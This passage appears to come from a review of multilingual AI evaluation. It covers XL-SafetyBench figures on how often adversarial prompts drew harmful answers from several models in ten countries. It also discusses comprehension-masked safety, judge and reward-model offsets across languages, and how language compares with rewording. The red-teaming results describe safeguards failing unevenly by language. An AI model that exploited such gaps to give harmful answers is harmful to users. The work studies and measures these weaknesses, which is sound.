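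Someone who prefers averaging can instead sample within each resource tier, as the previous section described, and treat the remaining 2 to 4 points as random error. That fixes the formula, but the tester now needs to know which tier a user's language belongs to, and has little reason not to report the tier averages.

A stronger reply is that a predictable gap may still come from a flaw in the test. Machine translation is also worse for languages with little text, and expert translators for them are harder to find. A badly translated benchmark would therefore produce the same ranking of languages for every model. DEPART's results are stronger evidence against luck as the main cause of the gap than against poor translation.

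Prediction also doesn't remove the need to test. When the researchers used a separate statistical method to predict scores for unseen languages, the predictions missed by about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. That is accurate enough to choose which languages to test first, but a clinic deciding whether to offer a service in Yoruba would want a measured score.

### Safety results for recent models

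A model that is accurate in a language may still behave unsafely in it. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on ten country-language pairs. It used 450 adversarial prompts per country about local matters, such as a fraud that exploits South Korea's housing deposit system, and native speakers chose which underlying requests to keep. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful or partly harmful answer from four of the models, all released by early 2026.

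| Model | US (English) | Türkiye (Turkish) | Japan (Japanese) | South Korea (Korean) | UAE (Arabic) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 33.8 | 58.0 | 45.3 | 63.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 30.9 | 38.9 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 21.1 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 31.3 | 21.1 | 38.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly safer than GPT-5.4 on average, but it is 19 points safer on the Japanese prompts and 16 points less safe on the South Korean ones. Grok 4.20 failed on 3.1% of the American prompts and on at least 21% in every other country, so its average failure rate of 30.6% is a poor guide for American users, and its American result doesn't predict how it performs elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low average failure rate but failed about five times as often on the Arabic prompts as on the American ones.

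These percentages do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Every prompt had already worked against one of three other models, all from OpenAI or Google, which may put newer models from those two companies at a disadvantage. The prompts also differ from country to country, so they are not a semantically equivalent set, and Choi and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of language from that of country. This matters little to a company launching a service in South Korea, because its users bring both the Korean language and Korean circumstances, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether Korean itself weakens a model's safeguards.

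The researchers also gave ten leading models 500 general-knowledge questions in the same ten languages. The models averaged 84.5% in Turkish and 84.4% in Korean, yet adversarial prompts succeeded 39.1% of the time in Turkey and 52.8% in South Korea. After the researchers removed each model's and each language's average, the correlation between knowledge and attack success was −0.03. Weak language skills do not explain the pattern, and a tester could not have inferred safety in Korean from a Korean knowledge test.

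Choi and colleagues wrote everyday requests that contained a culturally sensitive detail, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, and counted how often models noticed it. In one part of the study, they kept the country the same and changed the language, comparing English prompts with local-language prompts for seven countries. The averages were almost identical, at 47.54% and 47.48%. But models did better in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, by 0.9 to 6.3 points, and better in English for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The researchers call this pattern only suggestive, because the effects are small and the comparison covers few countries. If it holds up, a tester who looked only at the average would miss these differences.

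Developers' own tests can show smaller differences between languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% on single requests that break the company's rules. It describes the differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian as minimal. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.27% on that kind of test but still failed on 21.1% of the Arabic prompts in XL-SafetyBench. The results are compatible because the XL-SafetyBench prompts had already succeeded against another model, which makes them much harder. Similar performance on easier requests in seven widely spoken languages does not establish that safeguards hold equally well under attack or in other languages, such as Telugu.

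In the same test, Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances, although its overall failure rate was about 2%. A high overall score could hide a weak language in the same way. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again attributed a slightly lower overall rate mainly to requests about illegal substances. The company could identify the cause only because it had separated its results by topic.

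### When a garbled answer counts as safe

Separate scores can still mislead if the scoring rule gives credit for incompetence. A model that barely understands Hindi may answer a dangerous request with nonsense, and a test that counts only harmful answers would score this as a success. The joint exercise partly guarded against this by requiring acceptable answers to be relevant, and its annotators found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

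Choi and colleagues divide harmless answers into those in which the model recognised the harmful intent and refused, and those that were irrelevant or incoherent. They call the second pattern "comprehension-masked safety". It was rare among the ten leading models but common among the 27 models built for particular languages. The last column of the table excludes irrelevant and incoherent answers and gives the harmful share of the remaining answers.

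| Model (language) | Harmful | Irrelevant or incoherent | Refused | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (French) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Teuken-7B (German) | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Param2-17B (Hindi) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Sarvam-105B (Hindi) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |

On the same Hindi prompts, Param2-17B gave harmful answers less often than Sarvam-105B (24.2% against 34.7%), but it almost never refused. About nine in ten of its relevant answers were harmful, compared with about one in three for Sarvam-105B. If Param2-17B's developers improved its Hindi without changing anything else, the model could become much more dangerous.

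The last column is not a perfect measure either, because the prompts that a weak model manages to answer may be easier or more explicit than the rest. CroissantLLM's figures also leave out 100 of its 450 prompts, nearly all of them too long for the model to read. Across the 27 models, those with lower rates of harmful answers tended to have higher rates of irrelevant ones (a correlation of −0.81), partly because an answer cannot be both. Stronger evidence is that four of the seven models with the lowest rates of harmful answers gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers than refusals.

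A garbled answer is still a failure for the user, especially if the request was innocent. It also distorts comparisons between languages. A model may appear safer in a low-resource language (one with little training text) than in English because it understands less, and a tester who averaged the two scores would be counting its poor comprehension as safety.

### The price of separate scores

Measuring each language separately requires enough data for each one. To estimate an acceptability rate of about 85% to within 3 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 540 independent prompts. Ten languages therefore need about 5,400 answers, and repeated runs or several wordings multiply that number. Estimating only the average across those ten languages to the same precision would take about a tenth as many answers.

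Small samples make the lowest score across languages especially unreliable. If a model's true safety rate is 85% in each of 20 languages, and each language is tested with 100 prompts, the lowest score will typically be about 78% by chance. A regulator who acted on that result would be correcting a weakness that does not exist, and would probably find a different worst language next time. Retesting the lowest-scoring language with new prompts helps guard against this error and takes little extra work.

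A compromise called partial pooling keeps a score for each language but steadies it with information from the others. The estimate is a weighted average of the language's own score and the score that its features predict:

weight on own score = V/(V + E)

Here V is the variance of true scores around the prediction, and E is the error variance of the language's own score. If we borrow the 3.5 points that Uppadhyay and colleagues found on tests of understanding, V is about 12. With 100 prompts at 85%, E is about 13, so the language's own score gets about half the weight. With 540 prompts, E falls to about 2.4 and the weight rises to 84%.

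The method's weak point is the borrowed figure, which comes from tests of accuracy. The Turkish and Korean results suggest that safety may not vary with the same features. If the true differences in safety are larger than 3.5 points, the method pulls the results for unusual languages too far towards the prediction. In a small test, a result like Claude Opus 4.6's 21.1% in Arabic could shrink towards its 2% to 7% in the other nine languages, and the tester might miss the language that most needed attention.

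## The case that scoring creates much of the difference

Claude Opus 4.6's unusually high failure rate in Arabic depends on how the model answered and on how the scorer labelled the answers. Sceptics argue that the labelling creates much of the difference between languages. If a scorer is stricter in some languages than in others, scores will differ even where the answers are equally good. For any one language,

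average score = quality of the answers + scorer's offset

where the offset is how far the scorer overrates or underrates answers in that language. For two languages,

gap in scores = gap in quality + gap in offsets

Asking more questions makes the gap in scores more precise, but it doesn't separate the two parts.

Scorers can greatly influence results. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some models generally scoring higher than others and from disagreements about particular texts. For the sceptics' argument to hold, a scorer's behaviour must also change with the language.

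### Sentiment scores in eight languages

Dmitrij Żatuchin's *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, published in July 2026 and corrected in November, shows how hard such a change is to identify. Żatuchin collected 12,933 answers about 20 brands that operate in Central and Eastern Europe, using three AI services, 15 prompts and eight languages: Czech, English, Estonian, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and Slovak. A sentiment classifier then labeled each answer positive, negative or neutral. Positive answers scored the classifier's confidence in the label, negative answers scored minus that confidence, and neutral answers scored zero.

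Żatuchin fitted a crossed mixed model, which estimates a variance component for each facet when a study combines the facets with one another. He then refitted it without the English answers. The table gives variances in thousandths.

| Source of spread | Variance, all languages | Share | Variance, without English | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 0.61 | 1.46% | 0.32 | 2.23% |
| Language | 10.99 | 26.49% | 0.73 | 5.07% |
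| AI service | 0.68 | 1.64% | 0.09 | 0.60% |
| Prompt | 0.44 | 1.06% | 0.12 | 0.80% |
| Everything else | 28.78 | 69.35% | 13.23 | 91.30% |
| **Total** | **41.50** | **100%** | **14.49** | **100%** |

When all eight languages are included, language accounts for 18 times as much variance as brand. This result depends largely on English. The classifier labelled 591 of the 1,620 English answers negative (36.5%), compared with 77 of the 11,313 answers in the other languages (0.7%). Dropping English cuts language's share of the variance to 5.07%, whereas dropping any other single language leaves it between 26.8% and 28.0%.

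The figures 26.49% and 5.07% are shares of different totals, so the 21.42-point difference between them doesn't measure English's contribution. Brand's share, for example, rises when English is dropped, although its variance falls by almost half. Putting both figures on one scale wouldn't fix the problem, because the variance between languages depends on how far each language lies from an average that includes all the others, and so can't be split into separate contributions from each language. If seven languages have the same average score and the eighth differs by d, the variance is d²/8 among all eight and zero among the seven. One unusual language can therefore produce the whole component, in which case 26.49% would be a poor guide to how much Czech and Polish differ.

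The classifier may explain why English is unusual. Its developers trained it to recognise sentiment in tweets in Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and English is the only one of these languages in the study. A classifier that detects criticism in English but misses it in Slovak would produce this pattern. However, the classifier builds on a model already trained on text in many languages, and it labelled 214 Estonian answers positive, compared with 11 English ones, so it did not label every answer neutral when the language was missing from its sentiment training.

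The English answers may also have actually been more critical, or they may have been structured differently, which could affect the scores because the classifier read only the first 2,000 characters of each. Żatuchin had no human labels to distinguish between these explanations. Even a correct negative label would not show that an answer criticised the brand, because the classifier had no information about which brand the question concerned, so the label could reflect criticism of a competitor.

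The prompt component of 1.06% reflects differences between tasks, such as describing a brand, listing its strengths and weaknesses, or saying whether to recommend it. Because the prompts were not paraphrases of one another, the study does not show that language matters 25 times as much as wording.

Żatuchin's *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of brand recommendations, attributes only 2.9% of the variance to language and 21.8% to the model. The 2.9% figure shows that a language component estimated for one kind of score may not apply to another, even in the same field. It doesn't prove the classifier wrong, since Żatuchin warns against mixing the outcomes of the two studies.

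### Judges that score similar or identical content

Testers can learn more about a scorer by controlling the text it scores. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from the same specifications, such as the industry and the customer's problem. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. The researchers ranked the models in each language and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

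Tau was at least 0.70 between any two of the three languages for grammar, readability and fluency, but Chung and Freienthal report values around or below zero for coherence, which is whether the conversation makes sense as a whole. They conclude that the judge's assessment of coherence does not carry over between languages.

That conclusion is doubtful. For Finnish and Hungarian, the main text gives a tau of −0.17 and the appendix gives +0.28. The published average scores also rank the models almost identically in all three languages. The Estonian and Finnish rankings have a tau of 0.87 and differ only in the order of the top two models, which are within 0.02 points of each other. The dialogues were also not translations of one another, so a model may really have written less coherently in one language. The only human labels were in Estonian, and the three native speakers had limited agreement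 about coherence.

Rankings on grammar were stable, which is the more reliable result, but rankings can be stable even when scores differ greatly between languages. All six models scored lower on grammar in Estonian than in Finnish. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 1.61 out of 4 in Estonian and 2.22 in Finnish. Either the models' Estonian was worse or the judge graded it more strictly.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by having eight evaluators score the same answers in 23 languages, using a professionally translated set of questions and answers. Four evaluators were LLM judges and four were reward models, which developers train to rate answers so that other models can learn from the ratings. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges' average score was 3.20 in Italian, 3.25 in English and 3.71 in Hindi. The reward models also tended to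 give higher scores in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81).

Developers can easily miss these offsets because they usually check an evaluator by giving it a good and a bad answer to the same question and seeing which scores higher. If the answers have qualities q₁ and q₂ and the language has offset b, the offset cancels:

(q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂

A shift in scores between languages does not cancel out when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score, as a safety filter might. On safety questions, one reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it scored 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones above the same threshold. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", the worse answer, which accepted the premise, scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation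 scored +3.57 and passed.

Some of the judges' offsets may come from their instructions, which Zhou and colleagues also translated into each language. The instructions cannot explain the reward models' results, because reward models receive none. Uneven translation of the answers could still contribute. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, but neither is among the strongest current models.

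The researchers then subtracted each language's offset from the reward models' scores. The largest gap in acceptance rates between languages fell from 33.4 percentage points to 11.6 on average. Some of the gap remained because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, and because certain answers scored higher or lower in particular languages. The correction is safe only when the tester estimates the offsets from answers known to be equivalent. Subtracting each language's average score from the scores of a model's ordinary answers would also remove any real difference in quality.

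Scoring can shrink a gap between languages as well as create one, because an evaluator that overrates answers in languages with little training text would hide a model's weakness in them. Evaluators can also differ in the other direction. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which covers ten African languages, native speakers mostly gave higher scores than a GPT-5.2 judge did. A correction designed for one judge and one task may therefore make another test less accurate.

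### Separating the answer from the scorer

The most direct check is for people to label a sample of answers in each language. The judge's acceptance rate minus the human acceptance rate then estimates the judge's offset in that language. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, reviewed 180 answers in each of six languages. On questions about particular countries' history and culture, their LLM judge marked as many English answers correct as the reviewers did, but 14 percentage points fewer Hindi answers. If that estimate is right, the judge's scores would show a 14-point gap between English and Hindi even when the answers were equally correct. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on about 50 answers per language.

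Average agreement across languages does not reveal offsets like this. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 answers, and their agreement with a GPT-4o judge averaged 0.63 across languages on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people labelled each sampled item in 13 language settings, and 81.6% of their labels matched the dataset's automatic ones. Either figure would be possible if the automatic labels were biased towards "safe" in one language and "unsafe" in another. Testers need to know the direction of the errors as well as their number, especially when the number varies between languages as much as Vij and colleagues found in the joint exercise.

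Human labels do not remove the problem completely, because different people usually label each language, and the Hindi annotators may be stricter than the English ones. It helps to have bilingual annotators label answers in both languages, although they may still notice fewer faults in their second language.

Another option is to translate the answers and score them again. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five models 20 questions that called for everyday advice. An LLM judge gave the English answers higher scores than the Hindi ones. They then translated some answers from each language into the other. The answers first written in English still scored higher, although they were now in Hindi. Jain and Chopra conclude that the Hindi answers were worse and that the judge was neutral between the languages.

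Their results support the first conclusion better than the second. Let Q be the advantage in quality of the answers first written in English, and S the judge's bonus for any text in English, which is negative if the judge favours Hindi. If translation costs the same in both directions,

gap before translation = Q + S

gap after translation = Q − S

Q is the average of the two gaps, and S is half the difference between them. For example, if the gap were 0.2 points before translation and 0.8 after, Q would be 0.5 and S would be −0.3. The judge would then have favoured Hindi text, partly hiding the weakness of the Hindi answers. Jain and Chopra found that the answers first written in English scored higher both before and after translation, so Q is positive whichever language the judge prefers. The judge is neutral only if the two gaps are equal.

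This design depends on accurate translation. A translator may tidy up clumsy Hindi when translating it into English, or lose details, and either would bias Q if it happened more in one direction. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared judgments of answers in their original language with judgments of their English translations. The results were close for well-resourced languages but suggested that translation lost information in low-resource ones, where testers most need the check.

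Testers can also have several judges score every answer in every language. This crossed design distinguishes a judge that is harsh in general from one that is harsh only in Hindi. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) combined four judges with nine prompting strategies, such as giving the judge examples or asking it to reason before scoring. They collected over a million scores in 27 languages, mostly using reference answers written by people to keep quality roughly constant.

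The choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance, strategy for 1.2% and the interaction between them for 5.6%. Because of this interaction, a strategy that makes one judge more lenient may make another stricter. A separate analysis attributed 4.3% of the variance to language. Averaging over judges does not correct offsets like those Zhou and colleagues found, because most of their evaluators favoured the same few languages.

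Finally, testers can keep the answers fixed and change the language of the judge's instructions. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated their instructions from English into the language of the answers, the average score Gemma gave rose by 0.83 on the five-point scale, while Aya's fell by 0.32 (2.16 in Yoruba) and two Qwen models' fell by 0.20 and 0.10. The average change across the judges was only 0.05, so pooling them would make the instruction language seem hardly to matter. Not all of these changes reflect how judges handle language, because Gemma had scored unusually harshly with the English instructions and native speakers had checked only some of the translations.

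Elsewhere the effect was much smaller. When Chung and Freienthal translated their judge's instructions into Estonian, no model's average score changed by more than 0.11. Small average changes can hide large individual ones, though. Yeom and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were correct and varied only the language of that question. On average, the language had little effect on how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. But confidence in one correct French answer was 1.00 when the question was in English or French and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

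Changing the language of a judge's instructions shows whether that language affects its scores, but human ratings are still needed to determine which version gives the right score. For translations into African languages, translated instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation with human ratings under any strategy, 0.455, but gave Aya its lowest, 0.219.

### Gaps that remain with better scoring

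Better scoring increased the difference between languages in a study by Yeom and colleagues, which suggests that scoring did not create most of it. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models scored 19.8 percentage points higher in English than in Hindi when their chosen letters were compared with the answer key, a method that cannot be more lenient in Hindi than in English. When an LLM judge scored the same answers, the gap was only 3.8 points, but the judge had accepted many wrong answers. In the sample that people also reviewed, the judge marked 66.0% correct and the reviewers marked 37.9% correct. Errors in the translated questions probably account for some of the 19.8 points, so Yeom and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit on the effect of language.

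Mehrabi and colleagues' results for machine translation also suggest that real differences in quality matter. Language accounted for 32.5% of the variance in translation scores, but only 3.0% when the researchers removed the one dataset containing machine output and kept only human translations. That drop is what one would expect if the judges treated languages fairly evenly and the machine translations were worse in some languages than in others. The result is not conclusive, because removing the dataset also changed the mix of languages, and the human translations scored so close to the maximum that differences had little room to appear.

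Human annotators also find differences that automatic scores miss. In *The Invisible Gap* (2026), native speakers rated models' answers in Hindi, Kannada and Telugu written in the Latin alphabet. Their average scores out of 12 were 9.42 for Hindi, 7.11 for Kannada and 6.89 for Telugu. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave almost perfect scores even when a model had returned the English source text, which the native speakers noticed at once. The study had only 24 answers per language, and harsher raters for some languages could explain part of the gap.

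In the joint testing exercise, too, annotators traced most mismatches between languages to the content of the answers. Vij and colleagues also report a difference that a safety label alone would not show. Even when a model responded to a harmful request in Farsi by offering legal alternatives, the annotators found the supporting information better in English.

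## Does language move results more than rewording does?

Even with perfect scoring, a gap between English and Hindi could come from how the prompts are worded. A Hindi prompt is one of many ways to phrase the request in Hindi, and another phrasing might have produced a different answer. If rewording a prompt within English changes the result as much as translating it into Hindi does, the gap may have little to do with Hindi. Whether language has the larger effect depends on the outcome, the kind of rewording and the number of prompts.

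Changing the language may shift the political slant of an essay without affecting whether the model refuses to write it. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* warns that with automatic scores, some of the apparent effect can also come from the scorer.

Rewordings range from small changes, such as replacing "about" with "regarding", to large ones, such as asking for an editorial instead of a news report. A jailbreak is an extreme case, because an attacker picks the wording for its effect on the answer. The most effective jailbreak will almost always change a result more than translation does, but we can't infer from this how much results vary across the ordinary ways users phrase a request.

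The number of prompts matters because averaging over wordings reduces the variance from wording but not the variance from language, as the earlier error formula showed. With enough wordings, any language effect above zero will therefore exceed what remains of the wording effect. It is more informative to ask how many wordings that takes, and answering this requires testing several wordings in each of several languages.

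### Political writing in 16 languages

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) came close to this design. They had 11 models write about 14 topics, such as immigration and renewable energy, in 16 languages. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, which they call cells, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral, each from a different prompt.

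The researchers turned the passages into embeddings and trained a simple classifier to tell each cell's favourable passages from its unfavourable ones. They then applied it to the supposedly neutral passages. The average result, which they call the neutral point, shows which side those passages resemble more. Because the same model wrote both sides in the language under test, the measure needs no outside definition of the political centre.

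| Source of spread | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Passages within a cell | 88.02% |
| Language | 1.01% |
| Language-by-topic interaction | 6.42% |
| Topic | 3.13% |
| Model, including all its interactions | 1.43% |

Amayuelas and colleagues call all the variance below the first row systematic. Language and its interaction with topic make up 62% of it, and terms that involve the model make up 12%. The researchers conclude that the prompting language explains about five times as much variance as the choice of model. Languages also differed more than models did on all 14 topics.

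Those shares leave out the 88%. The two language terms come to only 7.43% of the total variance, and the spread among passages in the same cell is almost 12 times as large. If a tester uses a single prompt, the choice of prompt therefore matters far more than the choice of language. Averaging over several prompts changes the comparison:

| Prompts averaged | Within-cell variance left | Language terms |
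|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| 12 | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 50 | 1.8% | 7.4% |

Language affects results as much as rewording does at about 12 prompts. This is a rough estimate, which would be 17 if both language terms were at the low ends of their 95% intervals and nine if both were at the high ends.

The crossover also depends on what the tester wants to know. The 7.43% covers only the language effects that the models have in common. Someone testing a single model would add the interactions that involve both language and model, which raises the figure to 8.76% and lowers the crossover to about ten prompts. Someone who averages over all 14 topics also averages the language-by-topic interaction, which leaves

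1.01 + 6.42/14 = 1.47

for language. With n prompts per topic, the within-cell variance falls to 88.02/(14n), if the prompts' effects are independent. The two are equal at between four and five prompts per topic, or about 60 prompts in all. Most of the language effect has cancelled out by then, because no language leans the same way on every topic. Neutral passages about public transport scored 1.2 units higher in Chinese than in Portuguese, for example, while those about military strategy scored lower in Chinese.

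### What counts as a rewording

Each of the ten neutral prompts in a cell combined one of five genres, such as a news article or an editorial, with one of five aspects of the topic and one of five linking phrases, such as "about" or "regarding", so the prompts were not paraphrases of one another. An editorial about adapting to climate change and a news article about climate technology can differ in slant even if the model is consistent.

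Genre, aspect and linking phrase together account for only 6.0% of the within-cell variance, and all prompt effects shared by the 11 models account for at most 45.3%. The rest could come from models reacting differently to the same prompt, randomness in the writing, or errors in scoring individual passages.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the spread to the prompts rather than to randomness. They had five of the models generate the neutral passages again at temperature 0, which removes nearly all randomness in word choice, and the within-cell share barely changed (86.8%, down from 87.3%). Scoring error could still contribute to the spread. On individual passages, the classifier's scores had a rank correlation of about 0.34 with human ratings, while two human raters had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. The study also did not repeat identical prompts under identical settings, so it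 has no direct estimate of repeatability. Twelve is a fair guide to how many prompts this particular test needs, but 88% probably overestimates the effect of wording.

Changing the language had a larger effect than rewording when the researchers isolated the linking phrases and corrected for sampling noise, although whole prompts vary far more than languages do in the same data. Changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.284 units, about 1.7 times the 0.163 units from swapping one linking phrase for a near-synonym. Changing the model moved it by 0.085 units.

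Even this comparison may overstate the effect of language, because the study used only one translation of each phrase. All 11 models saw the same Thai phrases, so a slightly slanted phrase could have shifted every model's results in the same direction, and the shift would have appeared as an effect of Thai. The models' patterns were similar, with the average of ten models predicting the eleventh at a mean correlation of 0.61. This similarity makes a quirk of one developer an unlikely explanation, but it is equally consistent with a shared slant in the translations and a real effect of language. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that only a second, independent translation could separate the two.

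### A questionnaire with two translations and a rewording

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from −10 to 10. Each model answered the official English, Spanish and French versions four times. They then repeated the test with new machine translations from English into Spanish and French. Finally, they reworded all three official versions by machine-translating them into German and back.

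The table shows how far each model's economic score moved when the language changed from English. Negative numbers mean a move to the left. The researchers recalculated each shift on random resamples of the questionnaire to check whether it depended on a handful of statements. Shifts whose 90% interval excluded zero are in bold and are called robust below.

| Model | Spanish, official | Spanish, new translation | Spanish, reworded | French, official | French, new translation | French, reworded |
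|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | **2.13** | **2.66** | −0.03 | **4.78** | **5.63** | **2.59** |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.63 | **−1.91** | −0.94 | **−1.92** | −2.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | 0.25 | **−1.03** | **−1.72** | **−1.63** | **−3.06** |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | **−1.47** | 0.31 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Mistral Large | **−1.72** | −1.19 | **−1.56** | −1.31 | **−1.75** | −1.53 |

(In the reworded columns, the English version is reworded too.)

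Across both axes and all three language pairs, 13 of the 30 possible shifts were robust with the official questionnaires. Twelve of those stayed robust and kept their direction with the new translations, so flaws in the official translations are not the main explanation. But some results depended on the translation. Qwen-2.5's economic score was 0.31 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official versions, but 1.06 points further right with the new ones.

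Rewording changed more. Eleven of the 13 shifts remained robust after rewording, but five others became robust for the first time. GPT-3.5 no longer shifted to the right in Spanish, while the other four models all shifted clearly to the left.

Most of this change happened in English. Rewording the English statements moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.91 to 2.47 points, which makes Spanish and French look further left even if the answers in those languages stay the same. The gap between Spanish and French, which does not involve English, changed by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for Spanish and English and 1.1 for French and English. A tester who had only the reworded questionnaires might conclude that Spanish makes models more left-wing, when the result depends heavily on the English wording.

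On the economic axis, rewording mattered about as much as language. With the official questionnaires, scores moved from their English values by an average of 0.80 points in Spanish and 1.81 in French. GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of the five models, accounted for more than half of the total movement in each case. Rewording changed the differences between languages less on the social axis. GPT-4o's French score was 2.41 points more libertarian than its English score with the official wording and 2.42 points more after the rewording.

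Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not attribute the English changes to wording alone, because they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. Translating a statement into German and back can also change its meaning. Randomness between runs is less likely to explain the main language shifts, since every shift robust at the 95% level was more than twice its standard deviation across the four runs.

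When the test moved from English to the official Spanish or French version, the higher-scoring model changed in four or five of the ten possible pairs among the five models. Some of those models were nearly tied in English, however.

### Why some studies find few differences between languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice tools. Models often differed from one another, but their overall political leaning in the other four languages did not differ significantly from their leaning in English.

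How the data were prepared probably explains part of this result. The researchers first checked 15 models for consistency across wordings and kept only the six that passed at least half of the checks. They then averaged each model's answers over the wordings, sampling each wording 30 times. This removes much of the accidental variation that remains when a test uses one official questionnaire per language, so some of the shifts that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found might shrink with the same averaging. However, the nine excluded models may also be the ones whose answers change most with language, so a company that deploys one of them could not rely on these results.

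Language made a difference on one issue, environmental protection, which answers in German, Italian and Spanish favoured significantly more than answers in English did. This fits the *Clash of Languages* results, in which the interaction between language and topic was over six times as large as the general effect of language. A total over many issues can hide effects that would be visible if one issue were tested alone.

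Weeber and colleagues also trained two models on English party manifestos to make them more left-wing or right-wing. The models' opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. This is good evidence that these models' opinions are not separate for each language, at least when the languages are closely related.

More distant languages may behave differently. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven models the Political Compass in 14 languages, with 11 versions of the line that introduces each statement. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages on both axes, and Persian, Polish, Slovenian and Turkish often departed from the general pattern. But not all languages differed significantly from each other. Between 13 and 53 of the 91 language pairs did, depending on the model and the axis.

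This study crossed languages with wordings, as a fair test should, but it varied only the line introducing the political statements, and only slightly. One version asked what the model thought about the following proposition, and another asked for its verdict. For some models, the results varied little across the 11 introductions and substantially across languages, so language mattered more than the introduction for those models. Rewording the statements themselves might have given a different answer, since doing so changed the English scores greatly in the other study.

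A third Political Compass study, by Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), compared the effect of changing the language with that of assigning the model a different nationality. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, the study tested 15 models in 33 languages, and changing the language spread the results about two and a half times as far as changing the nationality. The study did not compare language with wording, and its questionnaires were machine translations, so translation errors may have added to the spread.

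### Reasoning and value judgments

Political leaning is an unusual outcome because it has no correct answer. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, looked instead at the reasoning that models write out before answering. They compared only responses that reached the correct answer, and used embeddings to measure how well the steps in one response matched those in another. A score of 0 means the steps are no more alike than unrelated sentences, and 1 means they are about as alike as a sentence and its translation.

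To separate the effect of language from that of wording, Sun and colleagues rewrote about 100 English questions from each of three benchmarks, trying to reuse as few of the original words as possible. Two models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered both versions. For 272 of the 337 questions with usable results, the reasoning was more similar between the two English versions than between English and the other six languages. The average difference in similarity was 0.090 (95% interval 0.077 to 0.103). The researchers set the ends of the similarity scale separately for each pair of languages, which can slightly favour the two English responses. They estimated this bias at no more than 0.024, and the difference remained in all six combinations of model and benchmark after they subtracted it.

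This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the language has a larger effect than a thorough rewording. Averaged over the six combinations, similarity was about 0.63 between the two English versions and 0.54 between languages, which is 0.37 and 0.46 short of a full match. The scale is too approximate for an exact ratio, but most of the mismatch between languages also appeared between the two English versions. Some of it may be ordinary variation between responses, which the control could not measure separately because it used one paraphrase per question and did not sample the same prompt repeatedly.

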